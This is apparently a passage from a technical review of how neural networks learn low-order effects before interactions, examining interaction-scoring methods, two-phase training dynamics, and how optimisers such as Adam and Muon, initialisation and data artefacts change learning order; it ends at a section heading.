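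A phrase can't occur more often than the shorter phrases inside it. If two tokens each appear in 1% of contexts, independently of each other, they appear together in only 0.01%. Suppose each token raises a logit by 1, and the pair raises it by a further 1. Each main effect then has a variance of about 0.01, while the interaction has a variance of about 0.0001. A learner with no preference for low-order effects could still learn the interaction later because its variance is a hundred times smaller. This is how Biderman and colleagues' concern about frequent patterns applies to text.

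The study by Chang, Tu and Bergen seems to support this explanation. They recorded when the model learned each of a million tokens in context, and token frequency explained 76% of the variance in learning time. The token's 5-gram probability and the context length, added in that order, each raised this by only about 0.1 percentage points.

However, their measure of learning time favours frequency as an explanation. It is the step at which a token's surprisal (its negative log-probability, in bits) is halfway between chance and its lowest value. With a vocabulary of 50,000, chance is 15.6 bits. A token that makes up 1% of all text has a surprisal of 6.6 bits once the model has learned its frequency. If the surprisal eventually falls to 2 bits, the halfway mark is 8.8, so the model passes it without using the context. The 76% therefore mostly reflects when models learn the constants b(w), and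 does little to explain why interactions might come late.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, also measured learning times for individual tokens, by fitting an S-shaped curve to each token's loss. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned frequent tokens earlier, as well as tokens it could predict from a short context. They reported the two trends separately, so frequent tokens may be learned earlier because they need less context. The length of context needed also measures the distance between tokens rather than how many of them interact.

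Their experiment with artificial data controls better for frequency. They trained a small transformer on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, using addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 23, and made every length equally common. The network still learned the lengths in order, from shortest to longest, so the order doesn't require short examples to be more common as a group. But individual short expressions were still much more frequent, because there are few possible ones and each recurs many times among the 51.2 million examples, while almost every long one is unique. The task also doesn't compare main effects with interactions, because even a single addition modulo 23 is an interaction. If both numbers are random, neither one alone predicts the answer.

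Frequency can't fully explain the order in every case. In the planted task of Lampinen and colleagues, a model learned a linear effect before a four-way interaction even though the two were equally strong and all input values were equally common. If frequency determines the order in natural text, a model should learn an interaction within a very common phrase before the main effect of a rare word. Under the strong claim, it should learn the main effect first even then. None of these language-model studies makes that comparison.

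## Interactions counted inside trained networks

Quanshi Zhang's research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University measures interactions one example at a time. The researchers hide parts of an input, record how the output changes, and work out how many parts each change depends on. They did this at successive training checkpoints of image classifiers, language models and networks that recognise 3D shapes, and report that low-order effects, which depend on only a few parts, appear first.

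### Scoring the parts of an input by masking them

Divide an input into n parts, such as image patches or words. For every subset T, keep the parts in T visible, replace the others with a fixed baseline value, and record the output v(T). The score of a subset S is

I(S) = sum over T in S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T)

where T runs over all subsets of S, including S itself and the empty set, and |S| is the number of parts in S.

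Suppose a sentiment classifier reads "not good", and its logit for a positive review is

- 0 when both words are masked
- −1 when only "not" is visible
- 3 when only "good" is visible
- −2 when both are visible

The scores are −1 for "not", 3 for "good" and −2 − (−1) − 3 + 0 = −4 for the pair. These scores and the starting value of 0 add up to the full output of −2. The pair's score is the finite difference described in the section on measurement. The group also counts a single part's score as an interaction of order 1, so its "low-order interactions" include effects that involve no interaction between parts.

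### AND, OR and the claim that a few scores are enough

Each score works like an AND, because it contributes to the output only when every part in S is visible. Describing redundant parts this way takes more scores than necessary. If "disappointing" and "uninspiring" each lower a logit by 2, and the two together also lower it by 2, the AND scores are −2, −2 and +2. A single OR interaction, which contributes −2 when at least one of the words is visible, describes the same outputs. The group therefore splits every v(T) into a portion for AND scores and a portion for OR scores, and chooses the split with the smallest sum of absolute scores. In this example, that sum is 2 with the OR interaction and 6 with the AND scores, so the OR description is chosen.

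The scores for all 2^n subsets together reproduce every masked output exactly, but this is true for any function. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, tested the stronger claim that a few scores are enough to approximate the outputs. They used image classifiers, a 3D network and language models with up to 14 billion parameters. Most inputs had ten parts, giving 1,024 masked versions and 2,048 possible scores. On average, 10 to 79 scores were large enough to matter, depending on the model, and the 100 largest reproduced the outputs with an R² of 0.997.

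Some of this sparsity comes from the procedure, which searches for a sparse description and fits twice as many scores as there are outputs. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) reports that the extracted interactions are sparser than plain AND scores, and that different networks share more of them. The group's proof of sparsity assumes that the network has no interactions above some order and that its output rises steadily, on average, as more parts become visible. These assumptions are reasonable for a well-trained network but may not hold for an untrained or badly overfitted checkpoint.

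### Two phases of training

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point*, added up the scores of each order at successive epochs. They trained LeNet, AlexNet and VGG networks on four image datasets, BERT models on film-review sentiment, and a network called DGCNN on 3D shapes. All of them followed the same course:

- Before training, most of the total strength was in medium-order interactions.
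- Early in training, low-order effects grew while medium- and high-order interactions faded.
- Later, interactions of gradually rising order appeared, and the gap between training and test loss widened.

The starting pattern mostly reflects how many subsets there are of each size. Ten parts form 10 subsets of one, 252 subsets of five and one subset of ten. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that if every score is random noise of the same magnitude, the total strength at each order is proportional to these counts, so it peaks at order 5. The medium-order interactions in an untrained network therefore need not reflect any pattern in the data.

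The early fading may also be only relative. In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count an interaction only if its score exceeds 3% of the average difference between the fully visible and fully masked outputs. They also divide the strengths by their average over all orders. If the average output difference grows from 0.1 to 5 as the network learns, the threshold rises from 0.003 to 0.15, and an interaction that stays at 0.01 drops out of the count although the network hasn't removed it.

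The match with the loss gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zhang, Lin and colleagues placed the boundary between the phases at the epoch when the gap began to widen. Independently of this choice, they found that low-order interactions dominated just before that epoch and higher-order interactions grew after it.

Ren and colleagues found the same two phases with AlexNet, VGG, BERT and DGCNN, trained by SGD for 256 epochs, or 512 for DGCNN. To make overfitting more visible, they randomly reset 1% of the training labels for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and 5% for photographs of birds. Some of the late high-order interactions in these runs may therefore come from memorising wrong labels. But the phases also appeared on Tiny-ImageNet photographs, film reviews and 3D shapes, which had no added label noise.

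These results support the claim that low orders come before high ones, but they provide little evidence on whether single-part effects come before pairwise interactions. Zhang, Ren and Lou found that orders 1 and 2 already dominated together in a VGG-16 network after 8 of its 256 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet. None of the three papers reports half-times for individual effects, which would show whether single-part effects came first.

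### What the proof assumes

Ren and colleagues present their theory as a proof of the two-phase dynamics. It doesn't follow gradient descent step by step. Instead, it treats an intermediate checkpoint as the solution of a regression on the masked versions of one example. The regression targets are the outputs of the fully trained network, and each predictor is an indicator that equals 1 when all the parts in a subset are visible. The theory then adds random noise to the predictors and assumes that

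- the noise shrinks as training proceeds
- its variance is 2^k·σ² for a subset of k parts, so it doubles with each order
- the noise on different subsets is independent

The variance formula comes from the definition of the scores. A score of order k adds and subtracts 2^k outputs, so if each output has independent noise of variance σ², the score has noise of variance 2^k·σ².

In the simplest case, the regression contains a single interaction of order k. That interaction's indicator equals 1 in a fraction 1/2^k of the masked versions, and the best fit is the final score divided by 1 + 4^k·σ². At σ² = 0.01, the regression recovers 96% of a single-part effect, 86% of a pairwise interaction and 9% of a five-way interaction. At σ² = 0.0001, it recovers 91% of the five-way interaction. As the noise shrinks, the regression recovers interactions of increasingly high order.

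The order of learning therefore follows from the assumption that noise affects high-order interactions more and fades during training. Ren and colleagues took the final interactions from the trained network and chose the σ² at each epoch that best matched the measured distribution. The match was good, but because σ² is fitted separately at every epoch, the theory can't predict when learning will happen. They acknowledge that it isn't clear how σ² relates to training time. The theory covers only the later phase in detail, and they explain the early phase as the network moving from its random starting interactions to the regression solution for large noise.

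### How the baseline, output and sparsity step affect the scores

The choice of baseline can turn a pure interaction into single-part effects. For example, when the function is the product x2·x3 and both inputs equal 1, masking an input by setting it to 0, its average when the inputs are balanced, gives the pair a score of 1 and each single input a score of 0. Masking with −1 instead gives each input a score of −2 and the pair a score of 4, the same coefficients that 0/1 coding produced in the opening section. For images, Ren and colleagues mask patches in an early layer by setting the outputs of its ReLU units to zero. Zero is the lowest value these units can produce, so this baseline is more like the −1 in the example than the average. They used a mask token for text and the centre of each cluster of points for 3D shapes. The two phases appeared with all three kinds of masking, which is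 encouraging, but comparing several baselines on the same network would better test whether the phases depend on the baseline.

The interactions also depend on the choice of output v, which the group usually takes to be the log-odds of the correct class, log(p/(1 − p)). With two classes, this is the difference between the two logits. With more classes, it can create interactions that the logits don't contain. Suppose there are three classes, the correct class has a logit of 0, and each of two patches raises the logit of a different wrong class by 3. The logits contain no interaction, but the scores for the log-odds are −2.36 for each patch and +1.71 for the pair. If each patch raises its logit by only 0.3, the scores are −0.16 and +0.02.

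As the logits in this example grow, the pair's score rises from 14% to 73% of a single-patch effect, although the network learns no interaction. Since logits often keep growing late in training, this growth could produce some of the late rise in interactions. It can't explain the whole rise, because the film-review task has only two classes and still showed both phases. Repeating the image experiments on the logit of the correct class would show how much of the rise remains.

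The sparsity step can move strength between orders. For "disappointing" and "uninspiring", two thirds of the total strength is at order 1 in the AND scores, but all of it is at order 2 in the OR description, even though the network's outputs are the same. An AND also contains main effects, as the opening section showed for two inputs. For an AND of k parts, main effects account for k/(2^k − 1) of the variance over all masked versions, which is 43% for three parts and 16% for five. A network that this method describes as having third-order interactions may therefore still be close to additive.

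High-order scores are also very sensitive to noise. If each output has independent noise equal to 2% of the full change in output, a pairwise score has noise of about 4% and a tenth-order score about 64%, both above the 3% threshold. The extraction procedure therefore allows adjustments of up to 2% in each output when it looks for the sparsest scores. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) argues that most scores below the threshold are zero. If so, the exact threshold should hardly matter. Repeating the count at each checkpoint with several thresholds and noise allowances would test whether this holds for partly trained networks.

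The choice of parts probably makes the measured interaction orders too low. In the image experiments, each part is a whole patch, so an interaction among pixels within one patch counts as order 1. Researchers can feasibly mask only about ten patches, and Zhang, Ren and Lou leave the rest of the image visible, so an interaction between a selected patch and an unselected one also counts as order 1.

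### A pairwise measure that gives a different picture

*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren et al., 2025) reports that networks represent low- and high-order interactions strongly and medium-order ones weakly. This U-shaped pattern appeared in image classifiers, language models, 3D networks and networks for tabular data. In the training runs examined, it was present by epoch 10 and persisted to the end. This seems at first to contradict the finding that networks learn high-order interactions late.

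However, Deng and colleagues use "order" differently. They always measure the interaction between two parts, i and j, and the order m is the number of other parts that are visible. For each set S of m other parts, they keep S visible, mask the remaining parts and compute Δ, the same finite difference as for the two words in "not good". They average Δ over all sets of size m, then average the absolute values over pairs and examples. If a network contains only pairwise interactions, Δ is the same for every S, so the measure is equally large at every order. A strong "high-order" value may therefore come from a simple pairwise interaction measured with the rest of the input visible. Δ equals the sum of the group's AND scores for all subsets made up of i, j and any selection of parts from S.

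The averaging can also produce the weak middle. With ten parts, there is only one possible S when m is 0 or 8, but 70 when m is 4. If Δ varies randomly around zero, averaging 70 values shrinks the result about eightfold. Replacing all the network's outputs with independent random numbers would therefore give a U-shape too. Running the measure on such numbers and on untrained networks would show how much of the bottleneck comes from training.

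The theory in the paper uses a similar argument. Deng and colleagues assume that the gradient of Δ averages to zero over sets of the same size, and derive a learning strength proportional to

(n − m − 1) / √(number of sets of size m)

For ten parts, this falls to 6% of its starting value at m = 5 and recovers to only 11% at m = 8. To match the measured curves, they replace n with a much smaller effective number of parts. The bottleneck describes how the interaction between two parts depends on what else is visible, rather than how many parts interact, so it neither confirms nor refutes the two-phase result.

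### Are late interactions overfitting or real structure?

Several results link high-order interactions to overfitting. Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave 0.17% of the training examples wrong labels and found that networks used interactions of much higher order for these examples than for correctly labelled ones. A network can't classify a mislabelled image using patterns that hold for the rest of its class, so it has to rely on details of that image.

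Zhang, Ren and Lou measured generalisation by splitting the training images of Tiny-ImageNet into two halves and training a VGG-16 network on each. They counted an interaction in one network as generalisable if it also appeared in the other network above the threshold and with the same sign. Generalisable interactions made up more than 70% of the total strength at order 1, compared with 32.75% at order 6. The generalisable share was also higher for positive scores (42.7%) than for negative ones (31.6%).

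Some of the decline with order would occur by chance. If each network picked five of the ten single parts at random, the two would share half of them on average. If each picked five of the 210 sixth-order subsets, they would share only about 2%. High-order scores are also noisier, so a real interaction is more likely to miss the threshold in one of the networks. For both reasons, agreement on 32.75% of the sixth-order strength is fairly high. Because the networks had no training images in common, it suggests that a substantial part of that strength reflects real structure in the images.

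*Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), reports that high-order interactions appeared on only a few examples during overfitting, which it calls confusing samples. Many of these interactions had opposite signs and largely cancelled out. Two networks with similar accuracy but different starting weights usually had different confusing samples. If these interactions all reflected real structure in the data, they should have appeared on the same images in both networks.

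Giving two networks the same first layer, copied from a trained network, made their confusing samples similar, even when each trained on a different set of 1,000 images. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues conclude that the random weights in the low layers determine which samples are confusing. For images, however, they apply the masks to intermediate features, so networks with the same low layers may respond to masking in similar ways. This could account for part of the agreement. Masking the pixels instead would avoid this problem.

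Order alone doesn't separate useful interactions from overfitted ones. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) proposes that generalisable interactions weaken steadily as order increases, while non-generalisable ones are strongest at medium orders. Random noise gives the same medium-order peak, so overfitted interactions may resemble those in an untrained network. Under this view, some low-order interactions are overfitted and some high-order ones are useful. In *Quantifying and Analyzing the Generalization Power of a DNN*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide training into three phases instead of two, and interactions become more complex and less generalisable over the last two. They call the non-generalisable interactions the direct cause of the gap between training and test loss.

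To test for causation, researchers have to change the interactions and see what happens to the gap. Deng and colleagues did this by adding terms to the loss that discourage a network from relying on interactions at chosen orders, in their sense of the word. These are the results for AlexNet on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Training loss | Gap between test and training loss |
|---|---|---|
| High orders suppressed | 0.093 | 0.384 |
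| Normal | 0.004 | 0.580 |
| Low orders suppressed | 0.004 | 0.761 |

The network with suppressed high orders had the smallest generalisation gap, but it also fitted the training data less closely, which tends to shrink the gap by itself. The other two networks are easier to compare because their training losses were equal. Suppressing low orders increased the gap by about 30%, and by about 20% in VGG-16. This is good evidence that relying on interactions that need a lot of context makes generalisation worse, although it doesn't isolate the effect of interactions among many parts.

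Such interactions can still be useful. In the tabular experiments, all variants reached similar test accuracy despite their different gaps. In the image experiments, the networks with low-order interactions suppressed were much more accurate when only the edges of an image were masked than when the masking was scattered at random, which suggests that they relied on the overall shape of objects. Zhang, Lin and colleagues note that test accuracy keeps rising in the later phase, so networks must still be learning something useful while the loss gap opens.

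Networks can also lose interactions they have learned. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Primitive Interactions During the Training of DNNs*, tracked interactions among components of a network's internal features and sorted them into five groups: reliable, withdrawn, forgotten, betraying and fluctuating. A half-time doesn't capture a rise followed by a fall, as with the linear cue in the planted tasks. A total for each order can also hide the loss if other interactions of the same order grow at the same time.

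## How the optimiser, initialisation and architecture change the order

Most of the theory above assumes plain gradient descent, which moves every weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, long the default optimiser for large models, and Muon, which DeepSeek used to train its V4 language model, do not. Changing the training procedure while keeping the task fixed can change which effect a network learns first, how much training separates learning one effect from learning another, or only how clearly the stages show in the loss curve. Few of the experiments use data with a known interaction built in, so some of what follows is extrapolation.

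### Muon removes the advantage of strong effects

Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. Without the averaging, it becomes sign descent, in which every weight moves the same distance at each step and the gradient determines only the direction. Muon does something similar to a whole matrix of weights. It splits the gradient matrix into independent directions, each with its own strength (a singular value), and sets all the strengths to about 1 before updating the weights.

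*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses spectral gradient descent in two-layer linear networks. This idealised version of Muon equalises the strengths exactly and omits momentum (the averaging of gradients over recent steps). In these networks, ordinary gradient descent learns modes one by one, with half-times roughly proportional to 1/s. Under spectral gradient descent from near-zero weights, the two weights behind every mode grow at the same constant speed, so a mode of strength s has size t² at time t until it reaches s.

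Under spectral descent, modes of strength 2 and 0.5 are equally large until t = 0.71, when the weaker one is complete and the stronger one is a quarter complete. The weaker mode reaches half its final size at t = 0.5 and the stronger at t = 1, the reverse of their order under gradient descent. With a fixed threshold of 0.2, the two would tie. Dragutinović and colleagues also prove that linear attention heads, which gradient descent learns one at a time, all grow together under spectral descent.

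### Small batches bring part of the order back

That analysis uses exact gradients, computed on all the data. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, argue that noise from small batches changes the result. Suppose the gradient along some direction is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. The noisy gradient then has the right sign 54% of the time, so the average step is 8% of a full one. Doubling the gradient doubles the average step to 16%, even though the size of each individual step doesn't depend on the gradient's size.

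For a two-layer linear network with strong noise, they derive a growth rate proportional to √u·(s − u), where u is the mode's current size. From a very small start, this gives half-times proportional to 1/√s:

| Update rule | Half-time at strength 2 | Half-time at strength 0.5 | Weak relative to strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, starting at 0.000001 | 3.6 | 13.1 | 3.6 times as long |
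| Spectral descent, exact gradients | 1.0 | 0.5 | half as long |
| Spectral descent, strong noise | 1.2 | 2.5 | twice as long |

Only the last column can be compared between rows, because the units of time differ. Extra layers widen the gap. By the same equations, the weak mode takes 2.8 times as long as the strong mode in a four-layer network, and the ratio approaches 4 as layers are added.

In their simulations of matrix reconstruction, Muon learned the modes in parallel with full batches and in sequence with small ones. The delays were longer than the theory predicts, which they suggest is because real batch noise is concentrated in a few directions. Smaller batches also gave vision and language models representations of lower effective rank, meaning fewer independent directions carried most of the variation. That fits the theory, but effective rank doesn't measure the sequence in which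 a model learns effects or how many features interact in them.

Small batches may not always be enough for a network trained with spectral descent to learn a shared rule. In one experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues, a linear network was trained to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats, using 14 of the 49 combinations and 14 examples per update. With SGD, the network learned a rule that also worked on the other 35 combinations, but with spectral descent it memorised the 14 training combinations.

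### What equal-sized steps would do to an interaction

These theories describe only linear modes, so their consequences for interactions have to be worked out separately. In the earlier example of a small SiLU network learning x1 + x2·x3 from weights of about 0.01, gradient descent at first moves the weight on x1 about 100 times as fast as the weight on x2. Sign descent with exact gradients moves both weights at the same speed, so the linear term loses this head start.

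With batches of 128 examples, sign descent learns the weight on x1 about 16 times as fast as the weight on x2. This ratio is 1 for sign descent with exact gradients and 100 for gradient descent. The gap reappears because the gradient for the weight on x2 is only 8% as large as its noise, so that weight makes 6% of the progress it would make with exact gradients, while the weight on x1 almost always moves in the right direction. Larger batches or more momentum would lower the ratio.

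The linear effect should still appear first in the network's function. A unit contributes to the linear effect through a product of two weights, a and w_1, and to the interaction through a product of three, a, w_2 and w_3. When the input weights all reach 0.1, the linear contribution is ten times as large as the interaction contribution. So equal-sized steps should narrow the gap between a linear effect and an interaction of the same strength without reversing it. This is a prediction for small, smooth networks, and neither Muon study tests it with a planted linear effect and a planted interaction.

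### A linear cue that SGD was slow to use

Dragutinović and colleagues tested the full Muon optimiser on a nonlinear network with two competing features. They added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a position that depended on the digit, so that a linear classifier could predict the label perfectly from that pixel alone. They trained a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers for 10 epochs in batches of 64. They then tested it on images where the pixel belonged to a different digit, to see whether the network relied on the pixel or the digit's shape.

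With the data held fixed, changing the optimiser changed which feature dominated. The network relied on the digit alone for much longer under SGD than under Muon. At the end of training, its answers still followed the digit more often than the pixel under SGD, but followed the pixel more often under Muon. Extending training to 100 epochs didn't change the SGD result.

Dragutinović and colleagues explain the result by the strength of the cues rather than a simple preference for linear ones, which should have made SGD favour the pixel. A digit covers many pixels, while each added pixel is on in only a tenth of the images and has a variance of 0.09. The pixel's variance grows with the square of its brightness, and when it was bright enough, the ranking switched and the Muon network became better at recognising digits without the pixel. The same switch appeared when only 90% or 95% of the training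 images had the pixel.

The experiment doesn't compare a linear effect with an interaction, though, because digits also contain strong linear effects. A linear classifier reached 87% accuracy on the two-class version in Nakkiran and colleagues' study. SGD may have learned a linear effect spread over hundreds of pixels before one concentrated in ten.

They also trained a small two-layer transformer on sequences that count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of a fixed size. This task does require an interaction, since the step size is the difference between two earlier numbers. After training on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, the SGD network handled the unseen step of −2 almost as well as the step of 2, but the Muon network didn't. SGD's advantage disappeared with the usual classification loss, with layer normalisation (which rescales the activations) and with added fully connected layers,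 all of which are standard in language models. The test also measures generalisation rather than which effect the networks learned first.

### Adam and a cue that gradient descent never used

In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared Adam with gradient descent on points from three clusters. One class is a single cluster at negative x1, and the other is two clusters at positive x1, one with positive x2 and one with negative x2. A straight boundary on x1 separates the classes fairly well, but one that bends with x2 does better.

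They trained a ReLU network with 100 hidden units on exact average gradients for 20,000 epochs. Under gradient descent, every unit lined up with the x1 axis and the decision boundary was a straight line. Under Adam, the units settled in three directions and the boundary was bent. For a simplified loss and fixed output weights, they proved that gradient descent and sign descent reach these two solutions.

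The cue that gradient descent left out adds little accuracy. With the experiment's cluster positions, a threshold on x1 alone classifies about 99.4% of points correctly, and a bent boundary of the kind sign descent finds classifies about 99.9%. Within each class, x1 and x2 are independent, so the best logit is a linear function of x1 plus a curved function of x2. The cue is therefore a curved main effect, not an interaction. The experiment shows that the optimiser can change whether a network uses such an effect at all, but applying this result to interactions requires extrapolation.

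Vasudeva and colleagues come closer to testing interactions by using the planted tasks of Qiu and colleagues, in which a simple cue competes with the true rule, a more complex one built from products of inputs. They report that networks learned the true rule better under Adam than under SGD. This would be expected if Adam shortens the delay that the cue causes in learning the rule. It doesn't imply that networks learned the rule before the cue, because a network can learn the cue early and still learn the rule well by the end of training.

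They also found Adam more accurate than SGD on six standard datasets with misleading cues, but SGD did better on the digit-and-pixel task when the pixel was faint. These results are compatible if an optimiser that levels out feature strengths helps when the misleading cue is the strong feature and hurts when it is the weak one. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) similarly warns that removing simplicity bias may not improve every task, although in its attention model Muon helps by speeding up learning of the component that gradient descent learns later.

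### A simplicity ordering that reversed

The most striking reversal is in Ren's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. The thesis takes four objects (a blue box, a blue circle, a red box and a red circle) and gives each a two-bit label. Ren trained a separate network on each of the 256 possible mappings from objects to labels, starting from the same weights each time, and measured convergence time by the area under the loss curve. A mapping counted as simpler if a compact set of rules could describe it in fewer bits.

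The table gives the correlation between description length and convergence time under the usual classification loss. A positive value means that networks learned simpler mappings faster.

| Network and input | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, attributes coded directly | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Fully connected, images | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| ResNet, images | 0.67 | −0.51 |

Neither Adam nor the ResNet reversed the order on its own. With squared loss, the correlation for the ResNet was −0.29 under Adam and indistinguishable from zero under SGD. A second measure of simplicity, based on whether similar objects get similar labels, showed no reversal, but under Adam it was also unrelated to the ResNet's learning speed. Ren leaves the cause open. The default learning rate was 0.001 for both optimisers, and at the same rate Adam usually takes much larger steps than SGD, so it would be useful to repeat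 the comparison over a range of learning rates.

The thesis measures the simplicity of whole mappings, not interaction order, but the two can be matched for some mappings. If colour and shape are each coded as plus or minus one, eight of the 24 mappings that give every object a different label use one bit for colour and the other for shape, so both bits are linear effects. In the other 16, one bit gives a single attribute and the other is the XOR of colour and shape. In the default setting, which codes the attributes directly, networks learned the eight linear mappings faster than the 16 with an XOR bit. This supports the weak claim, although the comparison is between separate networks.

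The reversal does not show that the network learned the XOR bit before the single-attribute bit. Ren reports it as a correlation over all 256 mappings, and 232 of them give at least two objects the same label. Those 232 mappings could account for all of the negative correlation. Also, when the inputs are images, shape is not a linear function of the pixels. Half-times for only the other 24 mappings, which give every object a different label, would show whether the XOR bit was ever learned first under Adam with the ResNet.

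### Starting weights, width and skip connections

Changes to initialisation and width mostly affect how visible the stages are. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues described earlier, larger random starting weights shortened the plateaus, while adding units shortened them only in some architectures. Giving the modes of a linear network equal strength removes the stages themselves, because the modes are then learned together.

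The arrangement of the starting weights matters as well as their size. Zhang and colleagues started some linear networks with large weights that were close to low rank, so that each unit's weights were nearly a combination of the same few patterns. The loss fell quickly from the start and then went through the usual stages. When the starting rank matched what the task needed, the loss fell quickly with no plateaus, but the network still ended with low-rank weights. A fast, smooth loss curve therefore doesn't prove that a network is in the kernel regime.

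Skip connections, which carry a layer's output past later layers, sped up learning in four-layer networks, but the networks still learned in stages. Learning was fastest with two layers bypassed, slower with one, and slowest with none. The weights of the skipped layers can stay near zero, so the network learns like a shallower one.

The data can change the visible stages just as much. Zhang and colleagues trained linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. The second plateau was longer for 3 against 5 than for 0 against 1. In the linear network, the strength s that governs this plateau is 1.38 for 3 against 5 and 3.90 for 0 against 1, so the 1/s law predicts that the plateau for 3 against 5 will be nearly three times as long.

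None of these experiments compares a linear effect with an interaction. Larger starting weights remove plateaus, but in a very wide network they can also lead to the kernel regime, where pairwise interactions lag much further behind linear effects than they do when features can change during training. So the loss curve may become smoother even as the delay between learning linear effects and learning interactions grows.

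### Networks that favour complex functions

*Neural Redshift* (2024) measures the complexity of the functions that untrained networks compute with random weights, using frequency, polynomial order and the compressibility of the outputs. It finds that the bias towards simple functions depends on common components: ReLU activations, residual (skip) connections and layer normalisation. ReLU networks keep this bias at any depth and weight size. With other activations, larger weights can produce complex functions, which helps on tasks such as modular arithmetic.

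With a sine activation, weight size can strongly affect how much of a unit's output variance comes from linear effects. Suppose units compute sin(w·x + b) on ten balanced binary inputs, with random b and each weight set to ω or −ω at random. Linear effects make up 96% of the variance of such units on average when ω = 0.1, but only 1% when ω = 0.785 (π/4), and interactions make up the rest. In a ReLU unit without a bias, the share of variance from each order doesn't depend on weight size.

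Results on untrained networks don't establish a learning order, but for a very wide layer of these sine units the order can be calculated. If gradient descent trains only the output weights, every product of inputs is an eigenfunction of the kernel, and the network learns a pairwise interaction tan²(ω) times as fast as a linear effect:

- At ω = 0.1, the linear effect is about 100 times as fast.
- At ω = 0.785, all interaction orders are equally fast.
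- At ω = 1.2, the pairwise interaction is 6.6 times as fast as the linear effect, and each higher order is faster again by the same factor.

This concerns interactions directly, and at ω = 1.2 it contradicts both the strong and the weak claim, since half-times in the kernel regime don't depend on effect strength. Yang and Salman's deep erf network, which learns all odd orders at equal rates, is a milder case. Such a sine network would be a poor choice for most tasks because it would need very many examples to learn even a linear effect. With 100 inputs, ordinary scaling sets the weights to about 1/√100 = 0.1, which gives the familiar order and factor of 100.

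## An experiment that separates learning order from artefacts

A checkpoint study can show linear effects appearing before interactions for reasons largely unrelated to how the network learns. For example, the linear effects may be stronger in the data, or the sample may be too small to reveal the interactions. Each artefact has a control, and an experiment with a planted task can apply all the controls at once.

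### Artefacts and their controls

Most learners pick up strong effects sooner than weak ones, so a fair comparison needs a linear effect and an interaction of equal strength. Noise in the inputs complicates this because it weakens interactions more than linear effects. Suppose a sensor flips each plus-or-minus-one input in 10% of examples. The noisy x1 explains 64% of the variance of the true x1, but the noisy x2·x3 explains only 41% of the variance of the true product, because an error in either input alone changes its sign. Effects that are equal in the clean variables are then unequal in the noisy data the network receives, so the experimenter has to match their strengths in the noisy data.

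Differences in input scale can also make a network rely more on one effect than on another of the same order. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) planted two features that were both linear in the inputs and made one larger. When each feature matched the label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the larger one. With a big enough difference in scale, they did so even when it was the poorer predictor. Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units produced it. Scale matters even more for interactions. Under Karkada and colleagues' eigenvalue formula, doubling x1 makes its linear effect about 4 times as fast to learn in the kernel regime, while doubling x2 and x3 makes their product about 16 times as fast. The experiment can control for this by giving every input the same variance and including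 it only once.

When inputs are unbalanced, their product contains linear effects (40% of its variance when both means are 0.5), and centring the inputs removes them. When inputs are correlated, removing the covariances may not stop one input from predicting the product of two others. In the earlier case where x1 equals x2·x3 in 90% of examples, no two inputs are correlated, yet x1 predicts x2·x3 very well. The experimenter should draw the inputs independently, or at least check that x1 is uncorrelated with x2·x3.

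Balanced binary inputs also equalise frequency, because x2·x3 is +1 in half of all examples, just as x1 is. In text, a particular pair of words is rarer than either word alone. An experimenter can avoid this by dividing the vocabulary at each of two positions into two equally common classes, and making the interaction depend on the classes rather than on individual words. Each combination of classes then occurs in a quarter of contexts.

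Even when a linear effect and a pairwise interaction have equal strength and frequency, the interaction must be found among more candidates. With 100 inputs there are 100 linear terms but 4,950 pairs. Suppose a researcher correlates the target with every candidate and looks for one that stands out. With N examples, the largest of M chance correlations is about √(2·ln(M)/N), so the number of examples needed is proportional to ln(M) divided by the strength of the effect. At equal strength, finding the pair takes ln(4,950)/ln(100) = 1.85 times as many examples as finding the linear effect. Any learner that isn't given the relevant inputs in advance should therefore learn the interaction somewhat later.

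A fixed training set may be too small for the network ever to learn the interaction. To control for this, the experiment can compare training on a fixed set with training on fresh examples. In the theory of Ghosh and colleagues, the test error on a fixed set follows the fresh-data curve until the model has learned everything the sample size allows. A delay that appears only after the two curves separate is therefore due to the sample size.

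Reusing examples can also help a network learn an interaction. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (Kovačević, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies targets that depend on the square of one weighted sum of Gaussian inputs. Such a square is closely related to a pairwise interaction, since (x2 + x3)²/2 equals 1 + x2·x3 when the inputs are ±1. SGD that sees each example once needs about d·log(d) examples. Gradient descent on the whole dataset needs only about d if the square levels off for large inputs, but it still needs about d·log(d) with an ordinary square and the loss used in earlier theory. The log(d) difference matters because the feature-learning theories predict a gap of at most that size between linear effects and pairwise interactions. Researchers should therefore report results for fresh and fixed data separately.

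### When the data or the sample size sets the order

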